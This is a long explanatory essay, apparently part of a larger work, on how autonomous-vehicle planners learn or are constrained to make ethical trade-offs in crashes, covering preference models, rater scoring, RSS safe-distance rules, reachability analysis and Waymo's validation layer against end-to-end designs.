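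Copying can also produce a manoeuvre that no driver chose. Engineers often train the network to minimise the squared difference between its steering and the driver's. Suppose a child runs out, and half the recorded drivers steer 20 degrees left while the other half steer 20 degrees right. The single angle with the smallest average squared error is zero, which takes the car straight into the child. Newer planners can avoid this by representing several possible paths at once. *SAFER* (2026) describes another fault, causal confusion, in which a network responds to something that merely accompanies the driver's action. For example, it may learn to keep braking because the car is already slowing down rather than because someone is in the road.

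Generated emergencies can supply some of the missing practice. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, found that 95.9% of one planner's collisions were planning failures, even though it detected other road users reliably. After further training on generated dangerous scenes, its collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, turned ordinary recordings into near-crashes and added a suitable avoidance manoeuvre to each. This cut one planner's collisions by 46.5%, although the benefit in closed-loop simulation varied between planners. Scenes like these teach a car to avoid collisions, but not which collision to choose when it can't avoid them all. The manoeuvres also come from the scene generator, so they don't reflect any human driver's values.

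### Rewarding a car for acting like people

Crashes are rare, but everyday driving is not, and people show some of their values in it. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that engineers write a reward for the task alone and let software correct it wherever the policy departs from normal human behaviour. If the policy often takes an action a in situation s that people almost never take, the correction is a penalty:

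$$H(s,a) = -c\sum_{a'} P_{\text{policy}}(a'\mid s)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{policy}}(a'\mid s)}{P_{\text{human}}(a'\mid s)}$$

The sum runs over all available actions and measures how far the policy's choices are from people's, and c sets the size of the penalty. Actions that people usually take and the policy neglects get a matching bonus. Suppose a cat is lying in the lane, and people drive over it 2% of the time and change lanes 98% of the time. The sum is about 3.2 if the policy drives over the cat 90% of the time, and 0.08 if it does so 10% of the time.

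Wu and Lin tested this on a simulated road with injured cats in some lanes. The task reward penalised collisions with cars and favoured driving straight, but ignored the cats. With the correction, the car hit far fewer cats and had about as many collisions with other cars as before. However, Wu and Lin generated the "human" behaviour from a rule that put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding cars, with some randomness added. The experiment shows that a car can learn a rule from behaviour that follows it, but not that real drivers follow this rule, and few people would want a car to hit another car to avoid a cat.

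The penalty depends on how unusual an action is, which can be very different from how bad it is. Drivers steer round both traffic cones and children, and if they are recorded doing so at the same rate, the penalty for failing to steer round either is the same. The method also assumes that most human behaviour is ethical. If most drivers pass cyclists too closely, it can reward the car for doing the same.

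### Rating possible paths

A recording contains only the path the driver took. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) points out that this gives a network few comparisons with nearby paths that would have been unsafe. Raters can provide those comparisons.

Xu and colleagues collected ratings of this kind for a public Waymo dataset. A trained rater watches a 20-second recording and picks the moment when the danger first becomes visible. A driving model proposes up to 64 paths from that moment, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the rater chooses three to score. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

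A planner's own path then gets a score based on the rated ones. If it is close to a rated path with r points, it scores

$$r \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

where d is its distance from the rated path divided by an allowed margin. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, the margin three seconds ahead is one metre to the side and four metres forwards or backwards. The planner gets the best of its three scores, averaged over two moments, and never less than 4.

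These ratings measure something other than closeness to the recorded driver, since the two measures were only mildly correlated among 19 planners that research groups submitted. Poutine used the rater score as its reward in reinforcement learning and scored 7.99. AutoVLA used closeness to the recorded path and scored 7.56, though the two planners also had different training data.

But Waymo's researchers built a value judgment of their own into the scoring system. The list of deductions takes 2 points off a path that hits a pedestrian, the same as for one that brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults, and they gave many of the worst paths less than 6, so they probably don't treat these two as equal. The minimum score of 4 then removes much of the difference between their ratings. A path that matches one rated 1 gets 4 points, and so does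 a path that turns right when every rated path turns left. If the path rated 1 hit a pedestrian, training a network on this reward alone would not favor the wrong turn over the collision.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which still uses the score as a test, describes the overall result as the mean across eleven scenario categories, so a one-point gain in construction zones offsets a one-point loss around pedestrians.

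The raters' instructions also rule out unavoidable collisions, because at least one of the three paths must score 6 or more, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. If every path hits someone, none should score that high. Raters also see what the other road users did next, so a swerve into a lane that happened to stay empty may look safe to them, even though the car couldn't have known the lane would stay empty.

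Another option is to ask people which considerations matter. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, asked 100 people on a Dutch university campus to rate ten considerations from 1 to 5 in various traffic scenarios. In life-or-death scenarios, physical harm averaged 4.61, psychological harm 3.69, the victim's own responsibility for the danger 3.11, damage to the car 2.01 and a person's usefulness to society 1.86. These ratings show which considerations people find more important, but the ratio between two ratings doesn't show how much worse people consider one harm than another. To measure that, researchers have to make people give up one thing for another.

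### Choosing between two actions

The usual way to turn raters' choices between two actions into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each action a score R and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose 90 of 100 raters would rather the car hit a parked van than a cyclist. The odds are 9 to 1, so the van's score should be ln 9, or about 2.2, above the cyclist's. If 75 of 100 would rather it hit a hedge than the van, the hedge's score should be ln 3, or about 1.1, above the van's. The hedge is then 3.3 above the cyclist, and the model predicts that 96% of raters would prefer hitting the hedge to hitting the cyclist, even though no rater was asked to compare those two. If a neural network produces the scores, it can also score situations that no rater has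 seen.

The scores measure how consistently people choose between outcomes, not how much worse one outcome is, so they aren't the explicit value function they resemble. Suppose 95 of 100 raters would rather scratch the bumper than break a headlight, while 75 of 100 would rather injure the car's passenger than a pedestrian. The gap in scores is 2.9 for the headlight and 1.1 for the injury. A planner that added up these scores would injure the pedestrian instead of the passenger to save the headlight. Asking raters to compare the headlight directly with the injuries would fix this case, but the engineer has to think of that comparison first.

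If every rater makes the same choice, the fit keeps improving as the two scores move further apart, so the engineer has to decide where to stop. If half the raters strongly prefer one option and half strongly prefer the other, the gap between the scores is zero, just as it would be if none of them cared.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this model to crashes. Their network takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, then stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. They wrote 200 scenarios, each a list of 40 numbers such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are on each path, and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of actions. The researchers trained a reward model on the raters' choices, then used PPO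 to train the policy on a reward that was 70% learned and 30% hand-written.

The researchers also had a rulebook that picks the action with the fewest casualties. The policy trained on preferences agreed with it in 17 of 40 tests (42.5%). When the researchers instead trained the policy directly on a reward they had specified, without human feedback, agreement peaked at 90.3%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because 90.3% can't be a score out of 40 and a peak during training tends to be higher than a final test score. Even so, direct training clearly worked much better.

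Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the network learned this accurately. They attribute about half of the policy's choices to this preference.

The results fit better with a simpler explanation, that the reward model overfitted to accidental features of its few examples. The policy didn't swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, although swerving left was correct under the rulebook in 100 of them. A policy that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. Raters who admire self-sacrifice should want the car to swerve left whenever the sacrifice is on the left, so it's hard to see how their preference could rule out that direction.

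The half of the scenarios that the researchers attributed to self-sacrifice may be the half in which the correct answer was to swerve left. If the test scenarios had the same mix, 20 of them called for a left swerve, and the policy got all of those wrong and 17 of the other 20 correct. In those other 20, it agreed 85% of the time with a rule for minimising casualties, which is surprising for a policy that had supposedly learned to value something else.

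In a graph caption, Mbrice and colleagues attribute the problem to "reward model overfitting". Overfitting was also why they had reduced how often they updated the reward model, from every 10 rounds to every 50. The improvement without human feedback shows that the problem came from either the raters' choices or the model fitted to them, but it doesn't show which. The researchers could check by counting how often the raters chose self-sacrifice, a figure they don't report. They could also swap left and right in every scenario and see whether the policy's choices swap too.

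Both percentages measure agreement with the rulebook, not moral correctness, and a program that simply ran the rulebook would score 100%. The rulebook is also open to dispute. Mbrice and colleagues say in some places that it minimises total casualties and in others that it minimises pedestrian casualties. If it counts only pedestrians, it will sacrifice the car's occupants whenever that spares a pedestrian, and self-sacrifice in those cases would count as agreement.

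### An ethical goal function

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues used a larger sample and a model that is easier to inspect. They recruited 89 people on campus and kept the answers of 87. Each person made 24 choices between two actions, with a third option of letting the car do nothing. Six attributes described each action: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, whether the car broke the law, and environmental harm.

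The researchers fitted a multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. Each attribute level has a weight, an action's score is the sum of its weights, and a higher score makes people more likely to choose it. These are some of the weights for scenarios involving severe injury or death:

| Attribute | Milder level | Worse level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury: 0.45 | Death: −0.70 | 1.15 |
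| Legality of the car's action | Fully legal: 0 | Severe violation: −1.87 | 1.87 |
| Victim's responsibility | Fully responsible: 0 | Not responsible: −1.89 | 1.89 |
| Victim's age | 80 or over: 0 | 20 to 49: −1.77 | 1.77 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal: 0 | High: −0.60 | 0.60 |

An engineer can read and check these weights, which is an advantage over a neural network. The check shows an alarming result. With everything else equal, the function scores killing someone without breaking any law higher than running a red light and severely injuring the same person. The first action scores −0.70, and the second scores 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42.

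The participants almost certainly didn't mean this. All of them said that the car should always consider physical harm, while only 13% said the same of legality. The mistake probably came from the fitting. Many of the estimates were correlated, with 13 pairs of weights in this model above 0.8, so the data provide little information about any one weight alone. Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several of the weights before measuring how well the model predicts. The mistake is easy to spot here because the weights are in a table, but it would be much harder to find in a reward model like the one in the Ethical Decision Head.

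Gros and colleagues also set the most important trade-off by hand instead of deriving it from people's choices in the main experiment. Their rule comes before any of the weights: if one action causes no more than minor injury and the other causes severe injury or death, the car takes the first. The rule is sensible, but it is an explicit value function for the cases where values matter most. They based it on a pilot study in which physical harm dominated people's choices. They left choices between these two levels of harm out of the main experiment because they expected that the other attributes would hardly matter.

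The simplified model predicted which of the two actions people chose 63.8% of the time on choices held back from the fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. Prediction was difficult partly because people disagreed. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They got 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions. A model that adds up separate weights also can't represent some of the views people reported, such as that a victim's responsibility mattered less if the victim was a child.

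The participants were not representative of road users. Most were students, 80% were between 18 and 24, and only 8% travelled mainly by car. Gros and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and want to repeat it elsewhere.

People in the earlier ratings study had asked for environmental harm to be considered too, and the researchers included harm to animals in that category. In the choice experiment, the examples of environmental harm were pollution, cracked roads and toppled light poles, and none involved animals. A car using these weights would have no separate weight for harming a dog.

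### Whether popularity justifies a weight

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018. People chose between two outcomes for a self-driving car that was bound to kill someone. According to *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), the scenarios varied nine factors: age, gender, social status, fitness, species, number of lives, whether people were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. Researchers measured each factor's effect by how much it changed the average probability of a choice. For example, if people spared a group 70% of the time when it was young and 40% when it was elderly, the effect of youth would be 30 percentage points.

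In their ratings study, Gros and colleagues object that such a figure doesn't reveal people's reasons. Someone may spare a child because children can't get out of the way in time, or because they have lived less of their life. Only the first is also a reason to spare a frail 80-year-old. Forcing a choice between two outcomes may also make people seem to care about things they would rather the car ignored. Social status ranked fifth in the Moral Machine but last in the ratings study, where people could say that it was irrelevant. The difference may also have come from the ratings study's younger, European sample.

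Researchers now use the survey to grade language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* compares each model's nine effects with the human ones and treats a smaller distance as better alignment. By this measure, a model that favours high-status people as much as the public did is better aligned than an otherwise identical model that ignores status.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, think this kind of reasoning fails. A survey establishes what people prefer, but facts about preferences alone don't imply that a car ought to act on them. Adding the premise "machines ought to have our values" only raises the question of what justifies that premise. Asking experts doesn't help either, since professional ethicists' judgments are biased in much the same ways. Kim and colleagues would take principles from ethical theory and use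 data only to establish the facts those principles depend on.

Supporters of public input can accept the logic and still want the surveys. Gros and colleagues regard moral disagreement as normal and compare the problem to democracy, which has to reach decisions even though people keep disagreeing. On this view, a weight can be legitimate because the people at risk had a say in it, even if the majority is wrong. Gros and colleagues also want the public to see the car's decisions and the reasons for them, and to send objections to the designers. Kim and colleagues' alternative is difficult too, because someone has to pick the principles and philosophers haven't agreed on them either.

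The democratic argument seems right about why the public should be consulted, but it doesn't justify using a survey's averages as they stand. Democracies don't let a majority vote on everything, and some participants in the choice experiment were uneasy about weighing people by age even though they did so in their choices. The argument also applies only when the public has actually been consulted, so neither two college raters nor 87 people from one campus can give a weight democratic authority.

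### What the engineer still decides

Engineers who learn from people don't have to invent every severity, and they can include values they would have forgotten. But the engineers still make choices that can change the result as much as any severity would.

What a model learns depends partly on what the raters see. Raters can take a motorcyclist's helmet into account only if the scenario mentions it. If they do, a model fitted to their answers can reproduce the helmet problem without anyone having specified it. The format matters too. Gros and colleagues chose written descriptions because six attributes are hard to show in a picture, but they cite earlier work in which more immersive formats often made people more willing to minimise total harm.

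The engineer must also choose how to combine the rankings of raters who disagree. Suppose a car must hit a wall, a van or a hedge, and three raters rank these from best to worst. The first ranks them wall, van, hedge; the second van, hedge, wall; and the third hedge, wall, van. Two raters prefer the wall to the van, two prefer the van to the hedge, and two prefer the hedge to the wall. Bradley–Terry gives all three options the same score, so the car treats them as equally bad, which none of the raters believes. The engineer could instead follow one rater, take a majority vote on a single pair, or let the car choose at random. These methods can lead to different crashes, and the raters' answers don't determine which method to use.

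## Putting fixed limits around a learned driver

Even a carefully trained policy may do something unwanted in an emergency that no simulation included and no rater scored. Goodall proposed using written rules to limit what the network can do, and several companies now build similar systems. A learned system proposes paths, and a separate validation layer checks them against fixed limits. If none passes, the car switches to a simpler fallback, such as braking in its current lane.

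### One swerve through the checks

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second (45 mph) on a dry road with two lanes in its direction. It is in the right-hand lane when a cyclist falls 40 metres ahead. The learned system proposes moving two metres to the left over the next 1.5 seconds, which would take the car past him. A motorcyclist is riding in the left lane, 15 metres behind the car at the same speed.

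The validation layer might start with the physics. If the car accelerates sideways for the first half of the manoeuvre and straightens out in the second, it needs a sideways acceleration of 4 × 2/1.5², or about 3.6 metres per second squared. Dry tyres can manage about 8, so the swerve passes. It also passes a check against traffic law, because the car may cross the broken line between the lanes. But the layer rejects the swerve because it would put the car only 15 metres in front of the motorcyclist, and the minimum safe distance at this speed is about 29 metres.

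The fallback brakes instead. Decelerating at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it comes to rest about 15 metres short of the cyclist, and the motorcyclist rides past in his own lane.

Engineers can test such a check without understanding the network that proposed the swerve. However, the check depends on what the car has detected, so it would have allowed the swerve if the sensors had missed the motorcyclist.

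### Safe distances

The figure of 29 metres comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought test driving could never show that a car was safe enough. They wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after every software change.

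Their main rule is that a car must not hit the one in front. In the worst case they consider, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until its driver or software responds, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap is at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

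where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the response time and a_accel is the rear vehicle's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear vehicle then brakes at a_rear or harder, and the front one brakes at a_front at most. The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

The motorcyclist and the car are both travelling at 20 metres per second. Assume a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 5 for the motorcyclist and 8 for the car. The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

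The proof that this works is short. Two vehicles can't collide without first coming closer than the safe distance. When the gap first shrinks to that distance, the rear vehicle still has just enough room to respond, brake and stop. If it always does so, it never hits the vehicle in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked this by computer, using a theorem prover to establish that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

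RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance, along with rules on right of way and poor visibility. It also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone on the road followed the rules, and the assumptions about braking and acceleration held, there would be no collisions. But a car that follows the rules can still be hit by someone who doesn't. RSS doesn't require a car to speed up when another approaches too fast from behind, because speeding up could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car ahead. It therefore does little to prevent the rear-end collisions that make up so many of Waymo's serious crashes.

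The proof holds only if the numbers put into it are right. If the rear vehicle is on a wet road and can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the 29 metres becomes about 59. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that allowing for the worst variations in vehicles and roads can make RSS far more restrictive, and that in some situations RSS can't guarantee safety. Conditions that change while the car is already braking hard are especially difficult. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, so this criticism came partly from inside the company.

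One response is to adjust the distance to the conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model to assess the conditions, lowers the assumed braking on slippery surfaces, and adds a margin that grows as speed rises or visibility worsens. This makes the limit more realistic, but also makes it depend on a neural network assessing the road correctly.

### The values inside a safe distance

Choosing the numbers in the formula also means balancing safety against traffic flow. If a_front were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example would grow to 54 metres. A gap that long would be very safe, but it would block busy roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the numbers. Mobileye notes in *Responsibility sensitive safety unwritten rules of the road* that one country might require larger gaps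 for safety, while another might prefer cars to fit in with the traffic.

This choice can determine what happens in an emergency. If the regulator assumed that motorcyclists brake at 7.5 metres per second squared instead of 5, the safe distance would fall to just under 15 metres and the swerve around the cyclist would be allowed. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and treats both as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

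Rules about pedestrians involve the same choice. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light. An approaching car may keep to its normal speed, and if she steps out too late for it to stop, the car isn't responsible. They also consider children hidden behind parked cars. The most cautious policy would assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, but they reject this as far too defensive. Someone therefore has to decide what a car should expect from places it can't see. In Santa Monica, a limit on the car's speed beside the queue would have depended on how fast the person setting it thought a hidden child might run out.

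### Working backwards from a crash

Safe-distance formulas assume a car speeds up and slows down predictably, but a car near the limit of its grip may also spin. Reachability analysis can account for spins. It starts from the states to avoid, such as contact or a spin, and works backwards to find every earlier state from which the car might be unable to avoid them. These earlier states resemble inevitable collision states, but their definition also allows for disturbances such as bumps in the road.

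The study by Jiang and colleagues of emergency avoidance on a slippery road shows how this works. They define a safety function h(x) that is negative when the car is clear of the obstacle and stable, and positive when it has hit something or become unstable. The value of a starting state x₀ is

$$V(x_0) = \min_{\text{controls}}\;\max_{\text{disturbances}}\;\max_{0 \le s \le N} h(x_s)$$

where x_s is the car's state s steps later. For a single path on which h is −1.0, −0.4, −0.1 and then −0.6, the result is −0.1, because only the most dangerous moment counts. The formula takes the best available driving against the worst disturbance. If V is zero or less, the car has some way to stay safe over the period considered.

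The exact calculation is impractical for a real car. Jiang and colleagues describe the car and obstacle with six numbers, and a table with 100 values for each number would have a trillion entries. They instead trained a neural network to estimate V, using data from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional test drivers. About 35% of the trajectories in that data ended in a collision.

They used this estimate to train a driving policy. States with a positive V carried a cost, and training limited the expected total cost, much as Li and Okhrin's system does. In simulation, the car had to steer around a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead and return to its lane without leaving the road. All three versions avoided the obstacle in every run. The full method also completed the manoeuvre every time, compared with 70% of runs for a version that considered only the car's current safety and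 90% for one that looked ahead but used a simpler method to enforce the limit. These are averages over ten random seeds. If each seed was one run, chance would produce a gap as wide as 10 against 7 about 21% of the time.

They then tested the policy on a production car at about 15 metres per second, with its electronic stability control off. They compared it with a conventional system that planned a collision-free path and followed it using model predictive control. Both avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy steered more smoothly. Its peak steering angle was 5.0 degrees, compared with 11.3 for the conventional system, and the car's peak rate of rotation was 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 32.1. The comparison appears to rest on one run of each system, and the obstacle was stationary.

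Engineers can also use reachability while the car is driving, by overriding any command that would take it into a state with a positive V. Jiang and colleagues instead applied their limit to an expected total while training the policy, so nothing in the finished car rejects an unsafe command. An override based on their network would also be subject to the network's errors, which matter most near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

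### Physics and traffic law

Some limits don't require predictions about other people. Tyres have a fixed amount of grip to share between braking and steering, so a path is possible only if

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$$

where a_x is the acceleration along the road, a_y is the acceleration across it, g is gravity and μ measures how much grip the road offers. A path that brakes at 6 metres per second squared while turning at 6 needs about 8.5 in total. On a road that allows 8, the car will slide. Rejecting such a path doesn't involve a value judgment, since a path that the car can't follow is no use to anyone.

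Traffic laws are different because a car can break them, and sometimes should. A check that never let a car cross a solid line would stop it from steering around a child, so Gerdes and Thornton preferred to treat traffic laws as costs. Researchers can also write a rule as a test that a path either passes or fails, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) does with safe distance. Such a test is easy to apply, but it gives the same result whether the car is ten centimetres or ten metres too close.

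### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo described its version of the hybrid design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* in December 2025. A large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model, is the basis for three systems. The Driver proposes paths, the Simulator generates traffic that reacts to them, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo first builds each system as a "teacher" model too large for everyday use, then uses it to train a smaller "student".

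The Driver learns by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, with the Critic's help. The Critic also searches road recordings for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them and tests the result before releasing it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic looks for everything from unsafe driving to uncomfortable braking. Any reward built from its judgments therefore weighs comfort against safety, but Waymo doesn't give the weights in either post.

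A separate validation layer in the car then checks the Driver's paths. In the 2026 post, Waymo calls this layer an independent, "AI-based" "hard backstop" that checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also lists reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among the layer's techniques.

A safety layer can use AI and still enforce a hard limit. For example, it may have a fixed rule to reject any path that comes within a metre of a pedestrian, while a neural network predicts where the pedestrian will be. The layer always applies the rule, but it applies it to a prediction that may be wrong. If the network predicts that the pedestrian will stop at the kerb and she keeps walking, the layer may approve a path that hits her.

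It's also unclear how independent the validation layer is from the Driver. In the 2025 post, Waymo says that one part of the Foundation Model generates both the car's paths and signals for validating them. If the Driver and the validation layer rely on the same wrong information about the road, they can make the same mistake. Waymo warns that a Driver without a good Critic risks "grading its own homework", but the Driver and the Critic are both built on the same Foundation Model.

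These are Waymo's statements about its own product, and it doesn't say how often the layer rejects a path or what the car does after that. Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that the whole system works well, but it can't show how much the layer contributes. The 200 million driverless miles in the post's title are also less than 1% of the 30 billion that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought a purely statistical proof of safety would need.

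### The case for end-to-end driving

Some of Waymo's competitors think that written limits on a learned driver are a mistake, or at least overused. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave his reasons on X in October 2025 (wallstreetcn, *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD*, 2025). He wrote that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" (quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*), and he thinks it's easier to learn them from data. He also argued that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined, so a car does better if engineers train them together.

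According to Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, one of the VP's examples is whether to drive around a puddle. The example supports his view well, because nobody wants to write down how much a splash matters compared with leaving the lane, and driving recordings must contain thousands of puddles. They contain very few drivers choosing between hitting a cyclist and hitting a van, so his argument is much weaker for unavoidable collisions.

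Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, objects to hybrids more directly. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says that combining written rules with an end-to-end network often gets "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity. He thinks a car has to cope with situations nobody anticipated, which is hard to do with rules. He describes Wayve's car edging forward at a turn with a blocked view until it could see, and slowing down in fog, and calls this behaviour emergent, meaning it came from training rather than from a rule.

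Kendall accepts some safety checks. He says that more data alone won't remove a network's errors, so the architecture has to be safe by design, and Wayve needs a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough. Wayve's systems also go through simulation and what he calls safety licensing before they reach the road. These checks assess the driver in advance, whereas a validation layer checks each path as the car drives.

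The Canadian company Waabi takes a similar position and calls its system "verifiable end-to-end AI". NVIDIA, which sells driving software to carmakers, is closer to Waymo. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety system that provides "guardrails". That car still needs an attentive human driver, but Soares describes the same pairing for future robotaxis in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*. According to Nikkei Business's report on the *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit* (2026), an NVIDIA manager explained at the September conference that both systems generate paths and an arbitration layer chooses between them. This resembles the pairing that Wang and colleagues used for three braking vehicles. To choose the better of two paths, an arbitration layer needs a score, which has to be based on values.

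Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Axios points out that stricter standards would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

Waymo and Wayve disagree mainly about whether a separate system should be able to overrule the network on the road. Waymo also trains its Foundation Model end to end, and Wayve also wants proof of safety. A good test would be to run the same driver through thousands of emergencies with and without its validation layer, especially if the test counted both the collisions the layer prevented and those it caused by rejecting a good swerve. In public, the companies instead argue from design principles and overall records.

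### When every path fails

Now suppose the cyclist falls 22 metres ahead instead of 40. If the car brakes fully at once, it will still hit him at about 7 metres per second (15 mph). It could move two metres to the left in that distance by accelerating sideways at 6.6 metres per second squared, but it would again be too close to the motorcyclist. The validation layer therefore rejects both paths.

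The car has to do something, so the fallback needs a way to rank violations. Counting them doesn't help, since each path has one. The swerve looks much better here because the motorcyclist is travelling at the same speed as the car and will hit it only if the car slows down before he can react. *ScenePilot* (2026) explains that a path can break the rule and still be harmless because RSS distances conservatively allow for a follower who reacts late and then brakes weakly.

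An engineer could program the fallback to choose an unsafe gap over a collision. That rule is enough for this example, but if the motorcyclist were two metres behind, the engineer would also have to specify how much risk to him is acceptable to spare the cyclist. With soft constraints, the engineer does this by setting the penalties.

RSS avoids this comparison by using responsibility as the test. It permits a swerve only if the car still meets its duties to everyone else, and cutting in too close to the motorcyclist would violate them. Under RSS, the car should therefore keep braking, even though it will hit the cyclist. This also ranks outcomes, because it puts not endangering a bystander above preventing a collision that is already under way, regardless of how badly either person would be hurt.

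### What braking in lane implies

The simplest fallback is to brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane. It needs no list of collision severities, but it implies a trade-off, because the car will hit whatever is ahead if it can't stop in time. If a child is in front of the car and an empty parked van is beside it, the car will hit the child at whatever speed remains rather than swerve into the van, however much worse the harm to the child would be.

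It is reasonable to accept this in most cases because braking makes nearly any collision with something ahead less severe. Ten metres of hard braking from 30 mph removes about 89% of the car's kinetic energy and reduces the impact speed to 10 mph. If a swerve goes wrong, the car can hit someone at almost full speed.

At city speeds, braking also needs less room than swerving. If a car can accelerate at 8 metres per second squared in any direction, it takes one second to move two metres sideways and straighten out, whatever its speed. The distance it travels forward in that second is proportional to its speed, while its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. The two distances are equal at 16 metres per second, or about 36 mph. Below that speed, a car that has room to steer around an obstacle also has room to stop for it.

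Braking also makes it easier to respond to several road users at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed their rules so that a car can work out its response to each road user separately. If it has to brake gently for one and hard for another, braking hard satisfies both requirements, but steering away from one person may take the car towards another. The rules also make braking the usual response in places without lanes, such as car parks.

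Finally, a car that stays in its lane doesn't choose whom to hit. It won't steer towards a motorcyclist because he is wearing a helmet, and people outside its path don't have to worry that it will swerve into them to avoid someone else. This will appeal to people who think causing a new harm is worse than failing to prevent an existing one. Other drivers can also predict what the car will do.

These arguments weaken at higher speeds and on slippery roads. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, a car braking from 15 metres per second would have needed about 38 metres to stop. If it started 40 metres from the obstacle's centre, the car and obstacle, each five metres long, were only 35 metres apart, so braking in lane would have ended in a collision at about 4 metres per second. Steering avoided the collision. Full braking can also be the wrong choice when another vehicle is close behind. In the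 simulations by Wang and colleagues, full braking did more than three times as much harm as the best constant level of braking.

Goodall's default, "brake and evade", would handle some of these cases better. A reasonable compromise is to brake in lane unless the car has a clear path around the obstacle, which is close to what RSS requires. But an engineer may also want the car to leave its lane and hit the empty van to save the child. She would then have to add an exception specifying which objects the car may hit to spare which people, and how likely it must be that the shape ahead is a child.

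## Finding out what a trained driver puts first

An engineer who adds that exception still has to check that the finished car follows it. A regulator deciding whether to allow the car on the road may not know about it. Either can test how the car behaves, study explanations of its decisions, or read any written values its makers gave it. These three methods can produce different results for the same car.

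### Repeating one emergency

The most direct test is to stage the same emergency many times and change only what the car can hit. Suppose a simulated car comes round a bend and finds one object in its own lane and another in the lane to its left. It's too close to stop, so it will hit one of them. A tester runs each arrangement 100 times, with small random differences in speed and position, and gets these invented counts:

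| In the car's lane | In the left lane | Hits the object in its lane | Hits the object on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | Van | 80 | 20 |
| Cyclist | Van | 30 | 70 |
| Van | Cyclist | 100 | 0 |

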